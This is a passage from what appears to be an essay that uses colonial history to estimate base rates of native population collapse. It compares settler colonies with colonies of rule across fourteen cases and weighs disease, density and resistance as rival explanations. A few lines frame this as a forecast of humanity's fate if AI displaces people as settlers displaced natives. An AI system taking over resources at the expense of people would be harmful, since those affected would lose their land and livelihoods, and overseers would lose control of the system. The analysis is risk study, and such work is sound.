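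That is a good account of what South African whites were trying to do, and it explains why they held on to power for so long. It is less useful for predicting native survival. If settlers with the same main motive drive natives out in one country and employ them in another, we can predict little from the motive alone. We also need to know whether the settlers had other workers.

Wolfe also protected his theory by calling South Africa a colony with settlers instead of a settler colony. Several writers on South Africa reject this. Thiven Reddy treats settler colonialism as the force that shaped the country's state and economy. Dladla and Webster trace white economic power there to both the conquest of land and the exploitation of the conquered people's labor.

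Schayegh raises a more serious difficulty. The field has tended to define settler colonies by their success, counting only places where settlers became the majority and won independence, which builds the result into the definition. In the table, Australia and the United States meet this definition, and native people became a small minority in both, a rate of 100%. Adding South Africa, Algeria, Southern Rhodesia and Kenya, where settlers also came to stay and took land, lowers the rate to two in six. A forecaster who uses the narrower definition therefore excludes from the start most of the settler colonies where natives remained the majority.

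Schayegh goes further, suggesting that exploitation and elimination were two versions of one attitude, since rulers who worked people to exhaustion also treated their lives as expendable. This is partly true, but it blurs a difference that mattered to the people concerned. As Schayegh acknowledges, colonial governments in Africa had reason to fight sleeping sickness among the people whose labor they wanted. A trekboer had no such reason to keep a San band alive on his grazing land.

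### Land and labor as separate questions

A scale running from land-seeking to labor-seeking would be better than two boxes, because it leaves room for Algeria and Peru. But a single scale has its own problem. It would put Kenya near the middle because settlers wanted a great deal of both land and labor, and Fiji near the middle because the British wanted little of either from Fijians. It is better to ask the two questions separately:

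| | Needed native workers | Could largely do without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted most of the good land** | Kenya, Southern Rhodesia, the Xhosa in South Africa | southern Australia, the San in South Africa |
| **Wanted little of the land** | India, the Congo | Fiji, trading enclaves |

The entries include peoples and regions as well as whole colonies, because South Africa and Australia each belong in two places. Australia's northern cattle stations should go with Kenya. Entries can also move over time, as the stations did after equal pay was introduced. Native people were probably in the most danger in the top right, where newcomers wanted their land and did not need them. Fiji suggests that being unneeded was much less dangerous when the newcomers did not want most of the land. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much land, energy and material AI would want, as well as whether it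 could replace human workers.

Needing native workers did not guarantee that colonizers would treat them well enough to survive. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned privately until 1908, company agents depended on Africans to gather rubber. Yet the agents forced them to do it with such violence that hundreds of thousands of people died, and possibly millions. The agents had quotas to meet and could move to another district when one was ruined. A settler in Kenya who meant to leave his farm to his children had more reason to care whether anyone would be left to work it.

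## What happened to native populations in each kind

As the Congo shows, what colonizers wanted does not settle whether native people survived. Population estimates are a more direct test. The table below covers six settler cases and eight colonies of rule. It gives the main estimate of the native population when colonizers arrived, with lower and higher estimates in parentheses, and the population low point, the smallest number reached afterward. "No lasting fall" means that the population grew over the colonial period as a whole.

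| Place | Before colonization (range) | Low point | Fall (range) | Native share today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settler colonies** | | | | |
| Australia | 2.5m (0.25–5.2m) | 80,000, 1930 | 97% (68–98%) | 3% |
| Tasmania | 7,000 (2,000–12,000) | about 300, 1831, then lower | 96% (84–97%) | 5% |
| Contiguous United States | 1.85m (0.7–5m) | 237,000, 1900 | 87% (67–95%) | 1–3% |
| California after 1848 | 150,000 | about 20,000, 1900 | 87% | under 2% |
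| New Zealand | 100,000 (100,000–150,000) | 42,000, 1896 | 58% (58–72%) | 18% |
| South West Africa (Herero) | 80,000 (40,000–100,000) | 15,000, 1911 | 81% (62–85%) | Herero 7%, all Africans over 90% |
| **Colonies of rule** | | | | |
| India | 175m (150–200m) | none | no lasting fall | nearly all |
| Java | 9m (4.5–10m) | none | no lasting fall | nearly all |
| Nigeria | 20m (15–25m) | none known | no lasting fall | nearly all |
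| Philippines | 1.5m (1–2m) | mid-1600s | a third to two-thirds | nearly all |
| Hispaniola | 250,000 (60,000–8m) | under 500, 1548 | over 99% | no separate people, some ancestry |
| Central Mexico | 10–25m (2.2–52m) | 1m, early 1600s | 90–96% (55–98%) | all Mexico: 6% speak a native language, 19% identify as native |
| Peru | 9m (2m upward) | 600,000, 1620 | 93% (70% upward) | about a quarter |
| Congo Free State | 15m (10–20m) | about 10m, 1920s | up to 50% | nearly all |

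The figures for New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines and the Congo are rough, because nobody took a usable census there until long after colonizers arrived.

### Estimating people nobody counted

The figure for a native population's low point usually comes from a census or a tax list, while the starting figure is inferred. Most of the uncertainty about how far a population fell therefore comes from the starting figure. For example, an estimate of 300,000 people in Australia in 1788 gives a fall of 73%, while an estimate of 750,000 gives a fall of 89% to the same low point.

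The disagreement is widest for the Americas. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reviews estimates of the population in 1492 that range from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million to Henry Dobyns's 90 to 112.5 million. The geographer William Denevan's middle figure of 53.9 million, built up from regional studies, has more support. About 5.6 million native people were left in 1650, so on Denevan's estimate the population had fallen by roughly 90%.

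Dobyns's high figure can't be used to measure the fall, because he assumed the size of the fall to calculate it. He multiplied the low point, about 4.5 million, by 20 and by 25, which assumes a fall of 95 or 96%. He chose those multipliers because he thought that well-documented populations had shrunk by about that much.

People can repeat low figures just as uncritically. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) criticizes some prominent people for believing that the population is closely known, when scholars' estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose data economists use widely, copied most of his figures for the years 1 to 1500 from an atlas published in 1978, before much of the regional research.

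### Where newcomers wanted the land

In 1930 the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown estimated Australia's population before 1788 at 250,000 to 300,000. Most of his informants' reports dated from the late nineteenth century, when disease and violence had already reduced the population. He suspected that his figure was too low, but other scholars repeated it for decades. The Australian Bureau of Statistics mentions archaeological finds suggesting that the continent could have supported 750,000 people.

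In *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline*, Williams, Tobler and colleagues (2024) combined four modeled estimates instead of using settlers' observations. One is based on past growth inferred from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, two on genetic diversity, and the fourth on how many people the land's plant growth could have supported. The median is 2.51 million people, with a 75% confidence interval of 1.13 to 4.41 million.

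That median is less reliable than it looks because the four estimates measure different things. The highest, 5.2 million, is the number of people the land could have fed, which may be far more than lived there. But Radcliffe-Brown's figure was almost certainly too low, and if the starting population was above 400,000, it fell by more than 80% to reach 80,000 in 1930.

Williams and colleagues also calculate that colonization caused about 2.4 million deaths between 1788 and 1861. Nobody recorded these deaths, so the figure is essentially their estimate of the 1788 population minus the fewer than 200,000 Indigenous people still alive in 1861. Recent research puts deaths from settler killings in the tens of thousands, possibly above 100,000. A lower estimate of the 1788 population means a smaller total decline, but a larger share of it due to killings. A toll of 100,000 would be about 4% of the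 decline if 2.5 million people lived in Australia in 1788, but nearly half if only 300,000 did.

The low point of Tasmania's native population is unusually well documented because the British gathered nearly all the survivors in a few places. Between 1830 and 1842, George Augustus Robinson, who ran a mission for the colonial government, persuaded most of the remaining palawa, as Aboriginal Tasmanians call themselves, to surrender. The government exiled them to offshore islands, where Robinson listed them by name. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) used his lists and other records to identify at least 311 people alive in January 1831.

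They then estimated the earlier population by starting with the survivors and adding back the decline that disease, falling births and the loss of hunting grounds would have caused since the 1790s. The estimates range from 3,848 to 12,106, depending on how many survivors the records missed and how much harm a severe form of scabies did. An older method, which multiplies the number of known bands by their likely size, gives 3,000 to 5,000.

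Byard and Maxwell-Stewart lean toward a palawa population of about 7,000, partly because of a check on violent deaths. If settlers killed four palawa for each of the roughly 200 colonists killed, they killed about 800. In most wars, fighting causes only about a quarter of the deaths, and hunger and disease cause the rest. If the palawa had numbered 3,848, killings would make up 59% of the deaths that the model attributes to war and lost land, which seems too high. But the check would fail if killings caused an unusually large share of the deaths in this war.

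The choice of population estimate makes little difference to the size of the fall. Keith Windschuttle, who argues that accounts of frontier killing are exaggerated, estimated only 2,000 palawa before colonization, and even that gives a fall of 84% by 1831. From 1832 to 1841, the mission on Flinders Island recorded 161 deaths among the exiles, and only seven babies lived to their first birthday. Other palawa survived outside the mission, including women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands and had children there. About 30,000 Tasmanians now identify as Aboriginal.

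In the United States, James Mooney of the Smithsonian counted tribe by tribe and estimated in 1910 that about 846,000 native people had lived in the area of the contiguous states before colonization. Kroeber lowered this to 720,000. In 1976 Douglas Ubelaker estimated 1.85 million, and Russell Thornton soon reached almost the same number by assuming that the population had fallen in a straight line from 1492 to 1800. Thornton later decided that the early losses had been much steeper and that the original population was more than 5 million. The census of 1900 counted 237,000 Indians, so the population fell by 67% by Kroeber's estimate, 87% by Ubelaker's and 95% by Thornton's later one.

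Genetic evidence supports a widespread collapse but can't show which of these figures is right. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a study of two hundred ancient and modern genomes in which the female effective population of North America fell by about half around the time Europeans arrived. Female effective population is the number of breeding women who would account for the genetic diversity in the sample. It is usually far smaller than the number of women alive, and the two can fall by different percentages.

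California's native population collapsed within one lifetime. About 150,000 native people lived there when the gold rush began in 1848, perhaps half as many as before the Spanish missions. By 1870 there were about 30,000, and by 1900 about 20,000. The historian Benjamin Madley counted between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians killed by soldiers, state militias and vigilantes from 1846 to 1873, and he thinks the true number was higher. Many more died of disease and hunger. Some Californians also wanted Indian workers, and an 1850 state law let them hold Indians in forms of bound labor close to slavery.

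New Zealand had a milder decline. The Māori population fell from perhaps 100,000 when James Cook arrived in 1769 to a low of 42,000 in the 1896 census. British settlers took most of their land, but Māori are now a larger share of the national population than native people are in Australia or the United States.

### Mass death under rulers who kept their subjects

India's population grew from perhaps 175 million in 1750 to 389 million in 1941, shortly before British rule ended. During that time, famines killed far more people in India than were living in Australia and the contiguous United States combined before colonization.

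Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, a few years after the East India Company began to tax it. Company officials thought that a third of the people, about 10 million, had died, but some historians now argue for a much lower toll. For the Indian famines of 1876–79 and 1896–1902, the writer Mike Davis collected estimates that add up to between 12 and 29 million deaths. The range is wide because village officials recorded deaths badly, especially during famines, and because researchers have to estimate how many people would have died in a normal year. Another famine in Bengal, in 1943, killed 2 to 3 million.

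Davis blames British policy for much of this, since the government let merchants go on exporting grain in the 1870s and kept relief wages so low that people starved while working for them. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy gives more weight to drought and to the difficulty of moving food and information. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel make a far larger claim, about death rates in general as well as famine. They calculate that India had some 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920 if the death rate of the 1880s was normal, and 165 million between 1881 and 1920 if the normal rate was that of England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The second figure depends on the assumption that Indians before British rule lived about as long as English people of that period, which is very hard to check. Both figures include deaths from the 1918 influenza.

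None of these disasters caused a lasting fall in India's population. The census figures were about 282 million in 1891 and 285 million in 1901, so a decade with two great famines nearly stopped growth without reversing it. The death toll of the 1876–79 famine was several times the Aboriginal population of Australia, but no more than about 4% of India's population.

In Java the Dutch caused deaths more directly, by making people work. Under the Cultivation System, which began in about 1830, the colonial government required villages to grow coffee, sugar, indigo and other crops for export, and paid them well below market value. At its height in the 1850s the system supplied more than half of the Dutch government's revenue. Dutch officials and Javanese chiefs received a share of the proceeds, so both had reason to push villages to grow more.

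de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma (2021), in *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism*, compared death rates with the number of forced workers across Java's districts for each year from 1834 to 1879. Where and when the government demanded more workers, more people died. In 1840 every additional 1,000 forced workers meant about 30 additional deaths. The likely reasons are hunger, exhaustion and crowded, dirty quarters in which disease spread. In the late 1830s there were about 120 forced workers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Simple multiplication, which stretches the estimate somewhat, gives 3.6 extra deaths a year per 1,000 inhabitants, at a time when the island's death rate was usually between 20 and 35.

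Officials might have demanded more labor from districts where people were already dying. To deal with this, de Zwart and colleagues used coffee and sugar prices in Amsterdam to predict how much labor each district had to supply, and found an even larger effect. That result is harder to interpret than the first because labor demands rose when prices were low, the opposite of what historians had expected. Officials may have been trying to keep their income steady.

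Historians still disagree about the effects of the system as a whole. Robert Elson found many signs that it made peasants more prosperous, while Anne Booth thinks living standards probably fell. Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken showed that places near the old sugar factories are richer today. These findings can all be true, since a railway built for sugar may help people a century later even if it did not help the workers who died.

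Java's population grew several-fold during the nineteenth century. Official figures show 4.5 million people in 1815 and 28.5 million in 1900, an increase of 2.2% a year. Bram Peper considers this rate implausible for the period and thinks the British officials who made the first count missed about half the population. His estimate of 8 to 10 million people around 1800 implies growth of about 1% a year. Forced labor did not clearly change the birth rate, so de Zwart and colleagues conclude that the population grew despite the Cultivation System.

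The same was eventually true of most of the region. Henley (2005) writes that Southeast Asia now has over 500 million people, perhaps 20 times as many as four centuries ago, after very rapid growth in colonial times and since. The population of the Philippines fell heavily in the first century of Spanish rule but was more than 7 million by 1903. The early figures for Nigeria are mostly guesses by British officials, but they show no collapse, and the census of 1952–53 counted about 30 million people.

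### Rulers whose subjects died out

The worst collapse in the table happened on Hispaniola, the island that is now Haiti and the Dominican Republic, where the Spanish wanted native workers more than anything except gold. Scholars' estimates of its population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, argues for 200,000 to 300,000, partly because Spanish officials listed 362 native chiefs in 1514. Since the office was hereditary, there were probably about as many villages 20 years earlier, with a few hundred people in each. He also bases his figure on estimates of how much food the island could grow, how many miners it would have taken to produce the gold that the Spanish recorded, and how much tribute Columbus expected.

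The Spanish later counted about 60,000 native people in 1508, fewer than 34,000 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514, when only one in ten was a child under 14. In 1548 the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 were left. Some of their descendants lived on in families with Spanish or African members.

Livi Bacci shows with some simple arithmetic how a few thousand rulers could ruin a whole people by living off them. Suppose 3,000 Spaniards lived among 150,000 Taíno, the island's native people, in 1502, and each Spaniard consumed three times as much as a Taíno. They would eat as much as 9,000 Taíno. Taíno farmers grew little beyond what they needed themselves, so it would take the work of 9,000 people, who also had to eat, to supply them. The Spanish also sent about 12,000 men to dig gold, and another 12,000 people had to grow food for the miners. The rest of the population,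 117,000 people, would have to do without

(9,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 + 12,000) / 117,000 = 36%

of what they normally ate. With ten times as many Taíno, the same demands would have taken only 3%.

The figure of three is a guess, and he does not offer the result as a measurement. But the calculation explains a difference between Hispaniola and the later conquests. Central Mexico in 1570 had about 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million native people. The same calculation gives a burden of under 4% there, even on the false assumption that Mexican farmers produced no surplus. The explanation also depends on the starting population, since anyone who begins with 8 million Taíno will find the Spaniards' demands trivial and will have to blame the deaths on disease.

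Central Mexico lost more people than any other place in the table. Newson gives a starting population of 10 to 25 million and a low point of about 1 million. The upper figure comes from Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook, who worked backward from tribute records. Published estimates run from 2.2 to 52 million, according to Book and Sword. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* notes that Ángel Rosenblat stood by his estimate of 4.5 million for all of Mexico, and that others would cut Borah and Cook's number by more than half. Rosenblat's figure implies a fall of about 78%, but few specialists now accept estimates that low.

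Peru's population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620. Here too, a few scholars have defended a much smaller starting population, of 2 to 3 million for the central Andes, which would reduce the decline to between 70 and 80%.

Losses also varied widely within both countries. By one estimate, the Andean highlands had lost about 71% of their people by 1571, and the neighboring coast 98%. In Mexico, too, the coast lost more than the plateau. Newson writes that by 1650 native people had disappeared from the tropical coasts but were still numerous in the highlands, where most of Spain's native taxpayers and mine workers lived. Their numbers began to recover in Mexico in the 1620s and 1630s, but in Peru only after 1750. A people could therefore lose nine-tenths of its members and still outnumber its rulers, which hardly ever happened in the settler colonies.

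The Congo's population loss is the least certain. The Belgian authorities took no general census until the 1920s, when they counted about 10 million people. A Belgian commission had guessed in 1919 that the population had halved since the 1880s, and the popular estimate of 10 million deaths combines that guess with the later count. Some historians think the starting population was much smaller and the loss between 1 and 5 million. Some of the loss came from fewer births rather than more deaths. Even by the highest estimate, the population fell by about 50%, much less than in Mexico or Peru.

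### The Herero

Settlers in German South West Africa wanted the Herero's grazing land, cattle and labor. When the Herero rebelled in January 1904, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, hoped to defeat them and negotiate. He objected to talk of exterminating them because the colony needed them to raise cattle and do manual work. Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha instead. Von Trotha's troops drove the Herero into the Omaheke desert and blocked the way back, and in October he ordered his men to shoot any Herero found inside German territory.

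Berlin canceled the order about two months later. The army then put the survivors in camps and made them work, and about half of the prisoners died. The usual estimates are 80,000 Herero before the war and 15,000 in 1911, though estimates of the prewar population range from about 40,000 to 100,000. About half of the Nama, who also fought the Germans, died.

The colony soon ran short of workers. In 1907 the government made Africans carry passes and take jobs with whites, and employers brought in men from Ovamboland in the north and from the Cape. The settlers had needed Herero labor, but this did not protect the Herero, because the general who decided whether they lived had no farm and did not need workers himself.

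### Counting the collapses

If a collapse is a fall of more than 80% in the native population, eight of the 14 cases qualify by the main estimates, an overall base rate of 57%. The rate is five in six for settler colonies and three in eight for colonies of rule. The table below shows how these rates change under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Settler colonies | Colonies of rule | All |
|---|---|---|---|
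| Main estimates | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Lowest starting estimates | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Overlapping cases merged | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Four African settler colonies added | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Spanish America moved to settler colonies | 8 of 9 (89%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Weighted by people | 98% | 11% | 12% |

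Settler colonies did worse in every row, but the margin varies widely. With the lowest starting estimates, the population declines for Australia, the contiguous United States, the Herero, central Mexico and Peru all fall below 80%. That row shows a limit and is unlikely to be accurate, because specialists have most clearly abandoned the lowest figures for Australia and the Americas.

Merging related cases is easier to defend. Tasmania is part of Australia and California is part of the United States, so the main count includes some people twice. Hispaniola, Mexico and Peru were all Spanish colonies, and conquerors and diseases moved from one to the next. Counting each group as one case leaves ten cases and widens the gap between the two kinds of colony.

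The difference in native population loss between the two kinds of colony nearly disappears when Algeria, South Africa, Kenya and Southern Rhodesia are counted as settler colonies. Algeria's Muslim population may have fallen by about a third between 1830 and 1872, and the San of the Cape were largely destroyed, but none of the four lost close to 80% of its native people overall.

Because Spanish America mixed the two kinds, how to sort it matters even more. Wolfe's theory says that colonizers who need native labor keep natives alive, and Hispaniola, Mexico and Peru are the clearest evidence against it. Classifying Spanish America's colonies as settler colonies would turn these cases into evidence for the theory. It would then look almost perfect, because no collapses would be left among the colonies of rule.

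The last row weights each case by population, using its main estimate or the midpoint of its range, and leaves out Tasmania and California to avoid counting anyone twice. A person living in a future settler colony was almost certain to belong to a population that later collapsed. For someone in a future colony of rule, the chance was about one in nine. That figure is low mainly because of India, which had more people than all the other places together. Without India it rises to 37%, almost the same as in the unweighted count. Yet about six in seven people in the collapsed populations lived in colonies of rule, nearly all of them in Mexico and Peru.

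Weighting by population shows what happened to the average person. A forecaster who wants to know what happens to a whole society when a stronger one arrives should count each society once, so India counts as much as New Zealand.

The result for South West Africa also depends on which population is counted. The Herero lost about 81% of their people, just over the threshold. The Herero and Nama together lost about 75%, and the colony's whole African population lost much less, because the war did not reach the Ovambo in the north.

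Fourteen cases are too few to make the gap convincing on its own. If the eight collapses were scattered at random among them, a split at least as lopsided as five in six against three in eight would occur about one time in eight. Merging the overlapping cases barely changes that chance. Moving Spanish America to the settler column lowers it to about one in 330, so how strong the evidence looks depends mostly on how three Spanish colonies are classified.

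The sample also consists of famous cases rather than randomly chosen ones. Livi Bacci writes that Cuba, Puerto Rico and Jamaica suffered the same fate as Hispaniola. Adding them would raise the rate of collapse for colonies of rule to six in 11, while adding Burma, Uganda and Vietnam instead would lower it to three in 11. Seven of the eight collapses took place in the Americas or Australia, among people with no earlier exposure to Old World diseases. Sorting the cases by earlier exposure would therefore separate the collapses from the rest at least as well as sorting them by what the colonizers wanted.

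## Disease, population density and resistance as rival explanations

By most counts, native populations fell further where newcomers wanted land than where they wanted labor, but the newcomers' aims may not explain the difference. Most of the settler colonies where native people died in huge numbers were in places that Old World diseases had never reached before, and many were thinly populated by people with few means of stopping a European army. Each of these conditions could have both raised the death toll and attracted settlers.

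### New diseases and familiar ones

Smallpox and measles had circulated in Europe, Asia and much of Africa for centuries. Most people there caught them as children, and the survivors were immune. Where the diseases were new, adults and children fell ill at the same time, so few people were well enough to nurse the sick or gather food. Easterly and Levine (2016) explain in *The European Origins of Economic Development* that trade across the Sahara and the Indian Ocean had long since exposed Africans to Eurasian diseases. The Americas, Australia and the Pacific islands had no such contact, and it was not unusual for 90% of the native population to die after Europeans came.

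The table below sorts four colonies by what the newcomers wanted and by whether Old World diseases were new to the native people. It uses the main estimate of how far each native population fell.

| | Diseases were new | Diseases were familiar |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomers mainly wanted land** | Australia: fell 97% | Algeria: fell by perhaps a third, then grew |
| **Newcomers mainly wanted labor or taxes** | Peru: fell 93% | India: no lasting fall |

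Newcomers wanted land in Australia and labor in Peru, but the two native populations fell by almost the same share, and the uncertainty in either figure is larger than the gap between them. In Algeria and India, where the diseases were already familiar, newcomers did more harm in Algeria, where they wanted land. In this table, prior exposure to the diseases makes a much bigger difference than the newcomers' aims, both where they wanted land and where they wanted labor.

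Algeria is a poorer test of land-seeking than the northwestern Caucasus, though, because the settlers in Algeria also needed Muslim workers. In the early 1860s the Russian army drove the Circassians off their land to make room for Cossacks and other settlers. The Circassians had lived with Eurasian diseases for as long as the Russians had. Most of them left for the Ottoman Empire, a great many died of hunger and disease on the way, and by most estimates fewer than a tenth stayed. The Circassian and Herero cases show that newcomers can kill or drive out most of a native population without introducing a new disease.

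Among the 14 cases counted earlier, the population fell by more than 80% in seven of the eight places where diseases were new and in one of the six where they were familiar. If the eight collapses were scattered at random, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 60, compared with one in eight for the split between settler colonies and colonies of rule. If an AI brought no accidental equivalent of smallpox, one in six would be a better starting point than eight in 14 for forecasting a similar collapse, although six cases are very few.

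Easterly and Levine warn against reading too much into this sort of comparison. All the places where diseases were new are in the Americas or Oceania, so their measure of deaths from disease is really a marker for those regions. Isolation also left people there without Old World technology and generally living at lower densities, which made it harder to keep settlers out.

### When the label depends on the deaths

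If a settler colony is defined by the European share of its population, native deaths can make a place count as one. Suppose 100,000 Europeans move to a country of a million native people, so that they make up 9% of the population. If disease then kills nine in ten of the natives, the Europeans make up half. The country would then be above the 12.5% that Easterly and Levine use as a rough threshold for a settler colony, even though no more settlers had arrived and their plans hadn't changed.

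In Peru, a census in the early 1790s counted about 136,000 Spaniards, around 13% of the population. If Peru had still had its original 9 million native people, those Spaniards would have made up about 1.5%.

Native deaths also drew in more settlers, because they left good land empty and weakened resistance. Easterly and Levine found that three conditions accounted for most of the variation in the European share of colonial populations: how densely native people had lived before contact, whether new diseases killed a large part of them, and distance from the equator. All three conditions favored settlers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Southern Africa was temperate and thinly populated, but its native people did not die on the same scale, and Europeans remained a minority.

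Settlers went to both Australia and southern Africa for land, but whether they came to rely on native workers depended partly on how many native people were still alive, which fits poorly with Wolfe's theory.

Sorting colonies by what the newcomers wanted when they arrived would avoid only some of this circularity, because newcomers often changed their plans once they saw who lived there and how many.

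### Why Europeans settled in some places and not others

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson wrote the two best-known papers on how conditions in a colony determined what Europeans did there. They wanted to explain why some former colonies are rich and others poor. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) argues that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and then demanded secure property rights and limits on government power. Where they expected to die, a small number of them set up a state to extract what they could. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes.

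A correlation between good institutions and high income would not prove this, because rich countries can afford better institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects income today only through its effect on institutions. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of these deaths, and both did much less harm to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, 70 to 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers died each year, compared with 11 to 13 of every 1,000 local soldiers in the same army.

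Across 64 former colonies, these death rates accounted for 27% of the variation in how well governments protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. Each extra point of protection on a ten-point scale multiplied income per person by about 2.6 (an increase of 0.94 in the logarithm of income, with a standard error of 0.16).

The intermediate result on European settlement is more useful for understanding native survival than the final estimate. In 1900, people of European descent averaged 32% of the population in the quarter of colonies where the fewest Europeans died, and 0.5% in the deadliest quarter. When Britain was choosing where to send convicts, a committee rejected an island in the Gambia River because it decided that too many would die there, even for convicts, and the government chose Australia instead. New Zealand was healthier for Europeans than Europe was. Australia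 and New Zealand were therefore among the safest places for settlers, and their native people were among the most vulnerable to diseases the settlers brought.

In the second paper, *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked at how densely native people lived in 1500. A dense population gave colonizers workers for their mines and often a tax system to take over, while a sparse one left room to settle. In 1900, Europeans averaged 18.7% of the population in colonies with below-median density in 1500, and 4.7% in the others. Across 91 former colonies, a 10% higher density in 1500 was associated with about 4% lower income in 1995.

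A Spanish expedition to the La Plata River in 1536 shows how population density could determine what kind of colony formed. The Spaniards founded Buenos Aires but could not enslave enough of the scattered, nomadic people nearby to grow food for them. Starving, they moved upriver to Asunción, where they enslaved a more settled and numerous people. That colony became Paraguay. Argentina later drew a larger share of European settlers and used little forced labor.

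Neither paper measures whether native people survived. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the "reversal" is about places, and that much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonization. High population density did not guarantee survival, since the native population of Hispaniola collapsed even though the island was fairly densely settled.

The mortality data are also in dispute. Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates measured within their own borders. The rates for Angola and Uganda came from a French campaign in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries came from the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers in Mexico. Hong Kong's rate, 14.9 per 1,000, came from a British force fighting near Beijing,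 while soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s died at a rate of 285 per 1,000.

The data also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease far more often. Campaign rates appeared more often for countries that are now poor. When Albouy removed the borrowed rates and controlled for the source of each remaining rate, the link between settlers' death rates and institutions almost disappeared.

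Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite good evidence of how many Europeans died in those places. They also said he had classified campaigns inconsistently, and that their results became stronger when they limited the influence of extreme death rates. The blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) reports that many economists still have doubts about the data. *The reversal of fortune thesis reconsidered* argues that the second paper's figures do not properly measure population density on arable land.

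Most of this dispute is about income, but the claim that Europeans settled in larger proportions where native people were few matters for native survival. Easterly and Levine found the same pattern in separate data on settlement during the colonial period. Settlers' death rates predicted settlement in some of their tests but not in others, so population density is the better-supported explanation. It is also a serious rival to motive, since a sparse population both attracted settlers and had fewer people to resist them.

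### Australia and New Zealand

In both Australia and New Zealand, British settlers wanted land, and Old World diseases were new to the native people. Yet the native population fell by about 97% in Australia and 58% in New Zealand. The settlers' desire for land cannot explain much of that difference.

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* (2026), Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who works on risks from AI, says she read only a little on the subject and put questions to AI models. She thinks Māori did better than Aboriginal Australians because they lived more densely, adopted firearms early, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate. These strengths also made them more valuable trading partners. The British settled New Zealand about 50 years later than Australia, when their treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment.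 Historians' work supports much of this, with some qualifications.

The difference in density between New Zealand and Australia depends on which estimate of Australia's population is right. With 100,000 people in 1769, New Zealand had about 0.4 per square kilometer. Australia had 0.04 if 300,000 people lived there in 1788, but 0.3 if 2.5 million did. Māori were more concentrated than the average suggests, since most lived on the North Island. They were also farmers, and after Europeans introduced the potato they grew a surplus they could trade for guns.

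Firearms did great damage among Māori before they helped Māori fight the British. The chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820 and came home with several hundred muskets. Other tribes had to arm themselves or face destruction, and by 1840 the wars between them had killed perhaps 20,000 people, far more than British troops ever did. Zabel recommends that a weaker party adopt the stronger one's technology as fast as it can. That may be good advice for a people as a whole, but in New Zealand the tribes that armed first used their guns against other tribes.

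Māori also rebuilt their forts (*pā*) with trenches and covered shelters that could withstand artillery. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders beat back an assault by a British force of about 1,700. The historian James Belich argues that British accounts long understated how well these defenses worked. But Britain could send more than 10,000 troops, and the colonial government confiscated over 3 million acres during and after the wars. Māori lost far more land through sales, and by the early 1890s they held about a sixth of the country.

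The clearest legal difference between New Zealand and Australia was the Treaty of Waitangi, which more than 500 Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The English text said the chiefs ceded sovereignty to the Crown, but the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, said they granted it *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept full chieftainship over their lands and villages. Both texts promised Māori the rights of British subjects. Britain made no such treaty in Australia. When the settler John Batman made his own agreement with Aboriginal people in 1835 for land around what is now Melbourne, the governor declared it void.

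The treaty itself probably did not save many lives. Governments often ignored it, and in 1877 New Zealand's chief justice called it "a simple nullity". In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived among some 80,000 Māori, many of whom were armed, so Britain had practical reasons to negotiate. The treaty was probably more a result of Māori strength than a separate cause of their survival.

The later date is a weak explanation too. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, and in 1837 a committee of the House of Commons condemned the way settlers treated native people. But some of the worst killing in Australia took place in Queensland after 1850, by which time officials in London had known about such violence for decades.

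Disease may explain more of the gap than Zabel suggests. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789 and killed perhaps half of the Aboriginal people in the area, and another epidemic spread through southeastern Australia around 1830. Measles, influenza and tuberculosis killed many Māori, but New Zealand had no nineteenth-century epidemic of smallpox, the deadliest of the new diseases.

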